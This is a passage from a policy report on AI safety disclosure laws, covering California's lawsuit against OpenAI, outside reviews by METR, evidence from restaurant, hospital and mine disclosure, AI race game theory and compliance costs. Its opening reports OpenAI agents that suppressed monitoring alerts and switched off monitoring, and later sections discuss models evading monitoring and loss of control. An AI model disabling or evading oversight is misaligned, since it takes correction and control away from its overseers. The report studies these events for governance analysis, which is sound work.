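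Bonta also cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This may fit SB 53's rule on deception better than the Hugging Face attack does, because the agents interfered with the monitoring itself.

Bonta is suing under two broader California laws, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. The penalty for unfair competition is only $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so a court order could matter much more to the company than the fines.

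Part of his case depends on what OpenAI had told the public about its safeguards, so other companies may respond to the lawsuit by saying less about theirs.

### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Fortune).

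OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project argued that a high cybersecurity rating alone triggered this requirement. OpenAI replied that the model also had to have long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for a long time, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have it.

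OpenAI admitted that the wording of its framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. Calvin answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project thought OpenAI should have fixed any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted the company's conclusion about autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

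OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. These may have been the best methods available, and OpenAI read its framework as not requiring the safeguards in the meantime, but a cautious company could have applied them anyway until it had a better test.

The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called a possible violation especially embarrassing because the law lets companies choose their own safety plan and change it when they need to.

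The dispute is evidence that published frameworks let outsiders catch possible violations quickly, since the Midas Project accused OpenAI within about a week of the release. But if OpenAI can resolve an ambiguity in its own favour when it releases a model, the framework will restrain the company much less than it seems to. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't settle who was right, because it involved different models in an internal test.

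### What outside reviewers learn

Journalists and watchdogs can only check what a company publishes. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with access to nonpublic information, so its reviews are a partial test of how much difference that information makes.

Some outside reviews have led Anthropic to revise its arguments. After METR, a nonprofit, read an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the people using it, Anthropic sent METR a revised version. METR (2026) expected the company to make similar changes to the public report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. In May METR (2026) again expected the public report to change. METR found weak points in Anthropic's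 arguments and got a response, but a better-argued report doesn't by itself make a model safer.

METR published its most informative review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against people's intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

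METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding them, since a detailed account of how a model avoids monitoring could be dangerous. But even a careful reader of the public report would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, with no way to tell.

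Redactions don't always have this effect. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement helps readers judge whether the redactions matter. SB 53 requires the company itself to explain what it redacted, which is much less reassuring.

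In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The organisations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

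These evaluators should be able to see much more than someone who reads a system card. However, METR can criticise Anthropic but can't stop it from releasing a model, whereas a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour.

The agreed scope of an outside investigation can matter as much as the investigators' access. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face incident, they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problems, according to Mission Local. They could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen warning signs in May. They produced an independent account of what the models did but left the company's own decisions mostly unexamined.

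### Restaurant hygiene grades

The best-known evidence that disclosure changes conduct comes from restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display in their windows the grade from their latest hygiene inspection, although some cities in the county left this voluntary for a time. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose after the grades appeared and that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene.

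Higher scores don't prove that kitchens were cleaner, because an inspector may be tempted to give a borderline restaurant an A. Jin and Leslie therefore also looked at the number of people who went to hospital with foodborne illnesses. They compared the change in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California between 1995 and 1999, a method known as difference-in-differences:

effect = (Los Angeles after − Los Angeles before) − (rest of California after − rest of California before).

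They estimated that the grades reduced hospital admissions for these illnesses by about 20 percent. They also found that customers moving to cleaner restaurants couldn't explain all the improvement, so the restaurants themselves must have become cleaner. For years this was one of the strongest examples in favour of disclosure.

Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) reanalysed the case in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. The 20 percent effect disappeared when they added more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report to the authorities. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before Los Angeles introduced the grades, so illness would have fallen afterwards even without them.

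An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose Los Angeles normally has 100 cases a year, but an outbreak raises the figure to 125 in the year before grading. If cases then return to 100 and nothing changes in the rest of the state, the comparison attributes the fall of 25 cases, or 20 percent, to the grades, even if they had no effect.

Ho and colleagues also ran placebo tests, applying the same method to other counties in Southern California, which hadn't changed how they graded restaurants. These counties showed the same apparent benefit. The grades may still have made some kitchens cleaner, but the main evidence that they made people healthier was wrong.

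Supporters of disclosure laws could easily make the same mistake with AI by crediting the laws if companies report fewer incidents in 2027 than in 2026. The number could have fallen anyway, because 2026 was an unusually bad year and companies had other reasons to improve their security.

### Hospital report cards

Disclosure did harm in another well-known case. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the number of patients who died after heart bypass surgery, by hospital or surgeon. David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, used national records of elderly patients on Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, to compare these states with others before and after the change.

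Doctors and hospitals could improve their figures by performing surgery better or by refusing patients who were likely to die. Looking only at patients who had surgery would therefore have made the report cards seem more beneficial than they were. Dranove and colleagues also followed everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not they had an operation, so patients who were refused surgery still counted.

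Dranove and colleagues found that surgery shifted towards healthier patients. The report cards had some benefits, because patients were better matched with hospitals. But overall, spending rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. They concluded that the report cards had reduced welfare, at least in the short run.

A surgeon might refuse riskier patients because doing so lowers the published death rate. Suppose 90 patients each have a 1 percent chance of dying in surgery and ten each have a 20 percent chance. If the surgeon operates on all 100, the expected number of deaths is 0.9 + 2 = 2.9. If the surgeon refuses the ten riskier patients, the published death rate falls from 2.9 percent to 1 percent on average. But if those ten each have a 30 percent chance of dying without surgery, the expected number of deaths among all 100 rises to 3.9.

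New York and Pennsylvania adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, which reduces the incentive to avoid sicker patients. But a surgeon can notice signs of frailty that aren't in the records and choose patients who are healthier than their records suggest.

AI companies have similar opportunities. A developer could choose easy tests, or train a model to do well on a published test without making it safer in other situations. The developer could also keep its riskiest work inside the company, where the duty to publish a report on each model doesn't apply.

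### Mine-safety records

The strongest positive result comes from mining. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, to include their safety records in their financial reports. The government already published these records elsewhere, so the law made almost no new information public and only put the records in front of people reading about a company's finances.

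*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett, 2017) compared mines owned by these companies with mines whose owners didn't have to file such reports. After the change, citations for breaking safety rules fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative to the other mines. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9 percent.

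The fall in productivity makes the result more convincing, because a company spending more time on safety might produce less per worker, while one that merely stopped recording injuries would have no reason to. Government inspectors issued the citations, so companies couldn't reduce them just by changing their own paperwork. As with the restaurants, the estimate assumes that the two groups of mines would otherwise have followed the same trend.

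Christensen and colleagues consider greater awareness of safety problems a plausible explanation. This suggests that even people with a strong interest in a company may not look up its safety record on a government website, and that executives may pay more attention to a number once investors can see it next to the profits.

### Which conditions hold for AI?

The mine owners had to publish figures that came partly from government inspectors, but AI companies mostly test their own models and decide how to describe the results. Embedded evaluators make AI disclosure somewhat more like the mines', but they depend on the companies' permission.

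Investors could also compare one mine's injuries and citations with another's, whereas AI companies' safety frameworks are too vague and varied for that. The companies would be easier to compare if they ran some of the same tests and published the results in the same form.

A count of incidents would be easier to understand, but it might rank companies in the wrong order. Suppose that *N* incidents happen at a company, which monitors a share *m* of its models' activity and detects a share *d* of the incidents in that part. On average it will record

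*R* = *N* × *m* × *d* incidents.

A company that has 100 incidents, monitors 20 percent of its activity and detects half of the incidents there would record 10. Another company that has 40 incidents, monitors everything and detects 90 percent of them would record 36. Someone who saw only the recorded totals would think the safer company was more than three times as dangerous.

If the companies also published *m* and *d*, outsiders could estimate the true numbers by dividing *R* by *m* × *d*. An auditor could estimate *d* by secretly planting known cases of misbehaviour and counting how many the monitors catch. The companies would also need to publish how much they use their agents, as mines report hours worked, because a company that runs ten times as many agents will probably have more incidents.

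This estimate assumes that the unmonitored activity is about as risky as the rest. That wasn't true at OpenAI, which was monitoring many training runs and most internal coding agents but not the tests that led to the attack. Those tests used models with reduced safeguards. A sensible disclosure rule would therefore require companies to report which activities they don't monitor, as well as what share these make up.

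Catastrophes are too rare to show whether disclosure makes companies safer. Christensen and colleagues could detect a 13 percent change in mining injuries because they had data on thousands of injuries, but epidemics don't happen often enough for anyone to detect a 13 percent fall in their risk. Researchers would have to study smaller failures, such as AI agents getting around restrictions without hurting anyone. SB 53 doesn't require companies to report most of these, so it provides little of the data researchers would need to find out whether it works.

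AI companies have investors, and some frontier developers already file financial reports. A rule like the one for mines could require them to include in those reports their incident rates and any serious disagreement with an outside evaluator. This would be cheap and wouldn't rely on ordinary users reading a safety framework. But investors care mainly about losses the company itself would bear. They may press it to prevent a hack that leads to a lawsuit, and worry much less about a catastrophe that would cost the rest of the world far more than the company could pay.

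## What do models of an AI race say about openness and the number of developers?

When an AI company reveals what its newest model can do, some competitors may respond by working faster and testing less. Researchers have studied such responses with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Their models give different results on whether openness makes a race safer, mainly because the researchers assume different things about how much luck is involved, whether rivals can respond to each other, and what exactly rivals share.

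### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI affects the outcome. It works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

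A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so this matters less when *µ* is large. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

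The result depends on what the teams know. They may know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everybody's. With an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would change who wins. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from teams that can see they are almost equally capable.

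Public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge, even in this model. With two teams and both *e* and *µ* at 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent if they also know each other's. The risk is lowest, at 50 percent, if neither team knows either capability. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research was close to this state of ignorance, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That does not describe today's AI companies well, because they test their models on the same public benchmarks.

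### Why a narrow lead is dangerous

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leading team is ahead of the next one by a gap Δ. The leader's safety is then

*s* = Δ / *e*, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

The follower's choice explains the formula. To overtake a leader with a safety of 0.4, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it almost a 20 percent chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40 percent chance of getting 0.5, an expected payoff of 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. But if the leader chose a safety of 0.6, the follower would overtake, because it could win with a safety of just under 0.4 and expect a payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 from losing.

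Extra teams make this worse because they tend to narrow the gap. If *n* teams have random capabilities between 0 and *µ*, they divide that range into *n* + 1 stretches with the same average length. The leader's advantage is one of these stretches, so on average it is

*µ* / (*n* + 1).

When *µ* is 1, the average gap is 0.33 with two teams, 0.17 with five and 0.05 with 20. With an enmity of 0.5, leaders with exactly those gaps would choose safety levels of about 0.67, 0.33 and 0.10. In this model, extra teams make the leader more reckless even if nobody else ever finishes an AI. This danger is separate from the unilateralist's curse, in which more developers create more chances for someone to release a dangerous model by mistake.

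More teams can reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability, because the winner from a large field is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. But this seems to happen mainly when the risk is already low. With an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk only if *µ* is above about 3.8, where the risk is already about 5 percent or less.

Lower enmity makes the race safer whatever the teams know. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the same formula to a pledge by every company to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the companies pledged half, and valued the causes they gave to as highly as their own profits, effective enmity in the example would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and the leader's safety would double to 0.8.

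### When luck matters

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its advantage. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, think this is unrealistic, because research involves luck and a weaker team sometimes gets there first. In their model of two competing states, the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

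exp(*m* × *k*₁) / [exp(*m* × *k*₁) + exp(*m* × *k*₂)],

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are their scores and *m* is the race's decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 percent if *m* is 6, and 98 percent if *m* is 20. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

Public information now reduces competition between states that discover they are far apart, because the weaker one has little chance of winning and the stronger one has little to fear. But states that discover they are close cut their precautions drastically. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a *µ* of 1.44, secrecy is more dangerous when *m* is below 6, and public information is more dangerous when *m* is above 6.

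The ranking changes because cutting corners gives a state less of an advantage when luck matters more. States that know they are close in capability quickly become much more careful. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly, and a weak one will still take risks in the hope of catching up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This makes the race more dangerous whatever the states know, because each state benefits less from its own precautions and so takes fewer. Public information can therefore be safer than secrecy because of the role of luck, not because of this change.

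Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Credible information might have prevented much of this race. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States, which was close behind, sped up a programme that President Eisenhower had not treated as urgent. These cases illustrate the theory well but are weak tests of it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked a few cases out of many and could not measure how decisive each race was.

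The risk of publishing AI capabilities depends on how decisive the race is. If a company can use a slightly better model to speed up its own research, a small lead may soon become a large one, and publishing could be dangerous. The case for publishing is much stronger if rivals regularly catch up and several can prosper at once. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as the technology matures. Physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission around 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. The Americans became more secretive and more hurried once they knew that a bomb would work.

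Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also find that uncertainty about who would win makes pausing rational in more situations. In their model, two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Both prefer to pause if each considers a disaster sufficiently worse than losing. Racing is most tempting when the states are almost level.

### When rivals can respond

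The teams in these models choose their precautions once. Real companies can watch one another for years and adjust their precautions, which gives them another reason to want information about each other.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep choosing how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They could agree to develop AI no faster than safety knowledge improves, and each could threaten to race if the other cheats. But if a firm can hide a new model for some time before deploying it, it can build a lead before its rival finds out.

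The longer it takes to detect cheating, the more tempting it is to cheat. When the risk of disaster is low, firms won't keep to the agreement even if they would soon be caught. When the risk is moderate, they can keep to it only if cheating is detected quickly enough, and when the risk is high enough, they can keep to it however long detection takes. Transparency makes restraint possible when the risk is moderate, but it doesn't guarantee it, because both firms racing at full speed is still an equilibrium.

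This is a formal argument for requiring companies to announce major capabilities before release, as Ball and Kokotajlo proposed. The 2013 model suggests the opposite when rivals are close and hostile. Announcements are useful if companies have agreed to slow down, or might, because companies can then detect cheating. Without any prospect of an agreement, announcements mostly show companies how fast they must work to compete.

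### What developers share

In his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom considered different kinds of openness separately. He thought that openness about safety methods and a developer's goals would probably be good. Sharing scientific results, source code and perhaps information about capabilities could make the competition closer just as advanced AI arrives, until no team could take time-consuming precautions and still win. But he also noted that competition might make developers close themselves off entirely, which would prevent outside oversight.

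The 2013 model helps explain why different kinds of openness have different effects. Sharing code or scientific results usually helps followers more than the leader, so it narrows the gap. Sharing safety methods means that precautions slow a team down less. Openness about goals can reduce enmity if a team finds that its rival wants much the same things, though it could increase enmity if the rival's goals are alarming.

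Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technology could build trust and reduce enmity. This makes the race safer only if enmity falls by a larger proportion than the gap. If sharing cuts the gap in the earlier example from 0.2 to 0.1, enmity must fall from 0.5 to 0.25 just to keep the leader's safety at 0.4.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) argues for complete openness. The paper models the period between the first AI that automates machine learning engineering and an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on the computation each lab uses for research would extend it to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the model can help explain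 such a race but doesn't predict one.

Gan calculates that if every lab immediately published its findings about capabilities, they would all choose the slower pace without a rule requiring it, because no lab could get ahead by hurrying. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so a lab would have to consider all the danger its research added, whereas a secretive lab considers only its own share. The more secretive labs there are, the smaller that share and the stronger each lab's reason to race.

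Gan's result is compatible with the 2013 model, in which teams that are exactly level take no precautions. Those teams can still win by skipping precautions, while Gan's open labs have no way to win. Gan admits that real releases fall short of this ideal, because they come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what the labs publish. A company that releases an older model while secretly working on the next one may help its followers catch up without ending the contest, which could be worse than either full secrecy or full openness.

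The catastrophe in Gan's model is also a loss of control over AI. The model doesn't cover attacks by people who have read the published findings, so anyone worried mainly about terrorists would have to add that danger to it.

Companies are unlikely to choose complete openness on their own. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), which analyses competition over two periods, finds that a developer that makes its model too open in the first period loses to its rival in the second. It also finds that a developer certain to lose should be as open as it can and take its profits early. If so, the companies most willing to open their models may be those that don't expect to stay ahead.

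Openness raises a different problem when a developer must decide whether to release a finished model's weights. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model delays only people who can't get something similar elsewhere. A state's hackers might steal the weights or use a foreign model, while a small hospital might have to wait. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers take just over a year on average to find a substitute, and defenders take about 17 months. After one year, 61 percent of these attackers and 50 percent of defenders would have one, so an immediate release would have given new access to a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers.

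However, less skilled attackers have hardly any substitutes, and a release would help nearly all of them. Commey compares four policies for an AI model: keeping control of it, giving defenders early access, releasing it with safeguards and releasing it with few restrictions. Each is best under some assumptions, and the results depend heavily on the ranges of values Commey allows. Commey's analysis is therefore more useful as a list of things to measure before a release than as an argument for or against open weights.

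### How people play the race

Experiments can test whether people behave as these models assume. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a typical game. In each round, a company chooses either safe development, which moves it forward by 1, or unsafe development, which moves it forward by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average. Every unsafe choice raises the chance that the company loses all its winnings at the end. Language models playing the game chose more extreme strategies than people did.

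In an experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who had fallen behind were drawn to unsafe development because it offered a chance to recover, even if they didn't generally like taking risks. This is some evidence that telling a company it is behind could make it less careful. But players also responded to how others had behaved, and the paper lists transparency among the ways to reduce the pressure to match a rival's unsafe choices.

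Role-playing games are less controlled but include governments, spies and broken promises. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants play states and AI companies. Players running companies often stressed safety to governments but neglected it internally. Deception was common even when players had agreed to slow down. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most frequent events, so a rival may obtain capabilities that a developer keeps secret from the public. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time, which is a reason to doubt that a small lead would be decisive.

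These observations come from the facilitators' recollections, and the game's designers built a race into the rules. The observations are better evidence of what people might try than of how likely they are to try it.

### What the models leave out

None of these models can show how dangerous the real race is, because nobody has measured the enmity between OpenAI and Google, or how far skipping a month of tests would improve either company's chance of winning. Small changes in such numbers can reverse a model's conclusion. The length of the race also matters. *To regulate or not* (2019), which models how strategies spread among competitors, found that society can sometimes benefit from more risk-taking when powerful AI is a distant prospect.

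Most of the models also assume that safety work only slows developers down, although a company that tests its AI system carefully may win customers who wouldn't trust a less reliable one. The teams in the 2013 model face no regulators, lawsuits, journalists or worried employees, so disclosure can't put pressure on them in the ways its supporters hope. The model can show how rivals might react to news about capabilities, but not whether the harm from those reactions outweighs the benefit of outside scrutiny. In an Effective Altruism Forum summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too much on any single model, including their own.

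### Capabilities and safety practices

In the 2013 model, the harmful information is about capabilities. A company can publish who is allowed to stop a training run, or how it protects its weights, without telling rivals how capable its next AI system is. Gan likewise treats monitoring how much computation labs use for safety as a different policy from open source, because monitoring makes no research findings public.

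The two kinds of information are harder to separate when a company reports a danger. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders prepare, but competitors also learned from it that Anthropic had a model with this ability. OpenAI's chief executive called the announcement "fear-based marketing".

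*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that finds a dangerous capability and can warn defenders. A rival may infer from the warning that the lab is ahead and speed up its own research. The most advanced labs have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. In one numerical example, 18 percent of advanced labs with a dangerous finding report it, compared with 28 percent of less advanced ones, and the rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. The warnings still make an accident slightly less likely overall. With a larger reward for reporting, more labs give warnings, but the rival speeds up after every warning and accidents become more likely.

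Adding a confidential channel to defenders reduces accident risk by more than six times as much, and the rival then speeds up after only about 8 percent of public warnings.

With the same numbers, a law that makes labs publish every dangerous finding would increase the risk of an accident by 1 percentage point per finding, because the rival's speeding up adds 4 points and the defenders' response removes only 3. If the law instead required confidential reports to a smaller group of defenders, whose response removes 2 points, each report would reduce the risk by 2 points, provided that nothing leaked and labs kept looking for dangers. These numbers are invented, and with different ones publication could be the better policy.

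The danger is greatest for models that competitors can't yet test themselves. Once a company has released a model, its rivals can try it, so a public report on its capabilities gives them less new information. California's SB 53 fits this distinction fairly well, since it requires developers to publish reports at release and to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. Confidential reports don't help competitors check whether a rival is keeping an agreement to slow down, but an inspector could tell them this without describing the rival's model.

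## Do disclosure rules favour large companies?

A safety framework takes roughly as much work to write whether a company has 50 employees or 5,000. Opponents of disclosure laws therefore worry that rules meant to restrain the largest AI companies will protect them from smaller rivals.

Suppose a law costs every developer $2 million a year in staff time, lawyers and outside advice. A company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.02 percent of it on compliance, while a startup with $10 million spends 20 percent. Some costs do grow with the company, because a large one has more models to test and more incidents to report. If *F* is the fixed cost and each dollar of revenue *R* adds a further cost *v*, compliance takes up this share of revenue:

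*F* / *R* + *v*.

Paperwork puts small companies at a disadvantage because its cost is mostly fixed. Monitoring AI agents does not, because the computing power it requires depends on how many agents a company runs.

Revenue can be a misleading measure of what an AI startup can afford, since some startups raise billions of dollars before they sell anything. The fixed cost of disclosure is a burden on a startup with little revenue and little funding, but that startup couldn't afford to train a frontier model anyway.

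### Andreessen Horowitz's alternative

Perault, arguing for small companies on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz, is as concerned about staff as about money. The largest platforms may employ thousands of lawyers, along with a policy team that can help regulators design rules the company finds easy to follow. A startup may not have a single lawyer. If the law punishes mistakes, the startup still has to check every statement it publishes, and if 50 states demand different disclosures, it must repeat this work many times. He expects the AI market to become more concentrated as a result. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, so it has an interest in this argument, but the basic point about fixed costs is right.

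His alternative is a short fact sheet called AI Model Facts. It would include:

- the date on which the model's training data ends
- the release date and supported languages
- the location of the company's headquarters
- links to the terms of service
- results on well-established benchmarks.

The duty to disclose would fall on developers of base models. A startup that only fine-tunes someone else's model would at most have to disclose facts it knows, because it can't vouch for how the original developer trained the model.

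The fact sheet would be cheap to produce and would help people choose a chatbot, but it wouldn't show whether a model could help make a biological weapon. It is quite similar to the basic report that SB 53 requires from smaller frontier developers. The fact sheet would cover more small companies, though, because SB 53 doesn't apply to models trained with less than 10^26 operations.

### What a threshold changes

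SB 53's main duties start at $500 million in revenue, so the startup in the example would pay almost nothing. A company that had just crossed the threshold would pay 0.4 percent of its revenue, which is small but still 20 times the share that the $10 billion company pays.

A threshold can also discourage growth. If a company makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue, it needs another $10 million in revenue to earn back the $2 million. A company at $499 million would therefore be better off staying there than growing to $505 million. This probably matters little in AI, because a company that doubles its revenue every year would grow past this range in a week or two. It matters more in slower-growing industries. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) cites evidence that some companies incur real costs to stay small enough to avoid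 a reporting duty.

Companies below the threshold save the $2 million and don't have to show their risk assessments to critics. This may help newcomers compete, but it is a problem for safety, because a model from a company with $400 million in revenue can be just as dangerous as one from a larger company. Each new duty also makes crossing the threshold more expensive. Illinois, for example, will require yearly audits at the same $500 million threshold. Lawmakers could reduce this jump in cost by phasing in duties as a company grows.

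### Regulating companies instead of models

Lawmakers also have to decide what the threshold should measure. Bommasani and colleagues see advantages in measuring computation, because a developer can estimate it before training a model and data-centre operators may be able to verify it. But they advise against relying on it alone, partly because it does not reflect how many people will use the model.

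Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, go further and argue that the law should mainly target companies rather than individual models. Dean Ball had led the criticism of SB 1047, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale. Their best example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed that bill. It beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. It belonged to a new generation of models that perform better when they use more computation to answer a question, which a threshold based on training doesn't count.

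Even the training computation is hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include a training run that failed and had to restart, or the computation used to produce artificial training data. If two states answered differently, a model could fall under the law in one but not the other. Companies would have a reason to stay just below the limit, and regulators would have to spend time checking their calculations. Computation also keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed limit would eventually cover companies far from the frontier and bring back the burden on small companies.

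Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, for example, applying the rules to any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They count only five to ten American companies at the frontier. This threshold would leave startups free to experiment and let regulators concentrate their limited expertise on a few organisations.

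Regulating the company also makes it easier to cover risks that don't come from a particular model, such as a spy on the staff or the theft of a valuable training method. A company could report its discoveries at regular intervals, so nobody would have to decide whether a modified model counted as new.

One objection is that a company could avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that with so few companies at the frontier, such a division would be obvious. They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities might spread to models that cost far less to build. They think the rules for large companies would still be necessary then but might not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for what those rules would not cover.

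SB 53 applies its main duties only when a model exceeds a computation threshold and its developer exceeds a revenue threshold. This protects small companies well, but it also exempts developers with large research budgets and little revenue, and those that find a cheap way to train a powerful model. A spending threshold would cover only the first group.

Fine-tuning may create another loophole, because a developer can start with an existing model and do much less training of its own. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes covering models whose fine-tuning took more than 15 percent of the computation used in the original training. If the original model was trained with 10^26 operations, that much fine-tuning would cost more than $15 million, so the rule would mostly affect large organisations.

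### How much does compliance cost?

The available estimates are rough, and most concern rules that differ from the ones now in force. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked leading language models to read a June 2025 draft of the RAISE Act and estimate how much work it would require. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart takes the wide range as a sign that the law's costs are unpredictable, but the variation may be due as much to the use of chatbots. The draft also included outside audits, which New York later dropped.

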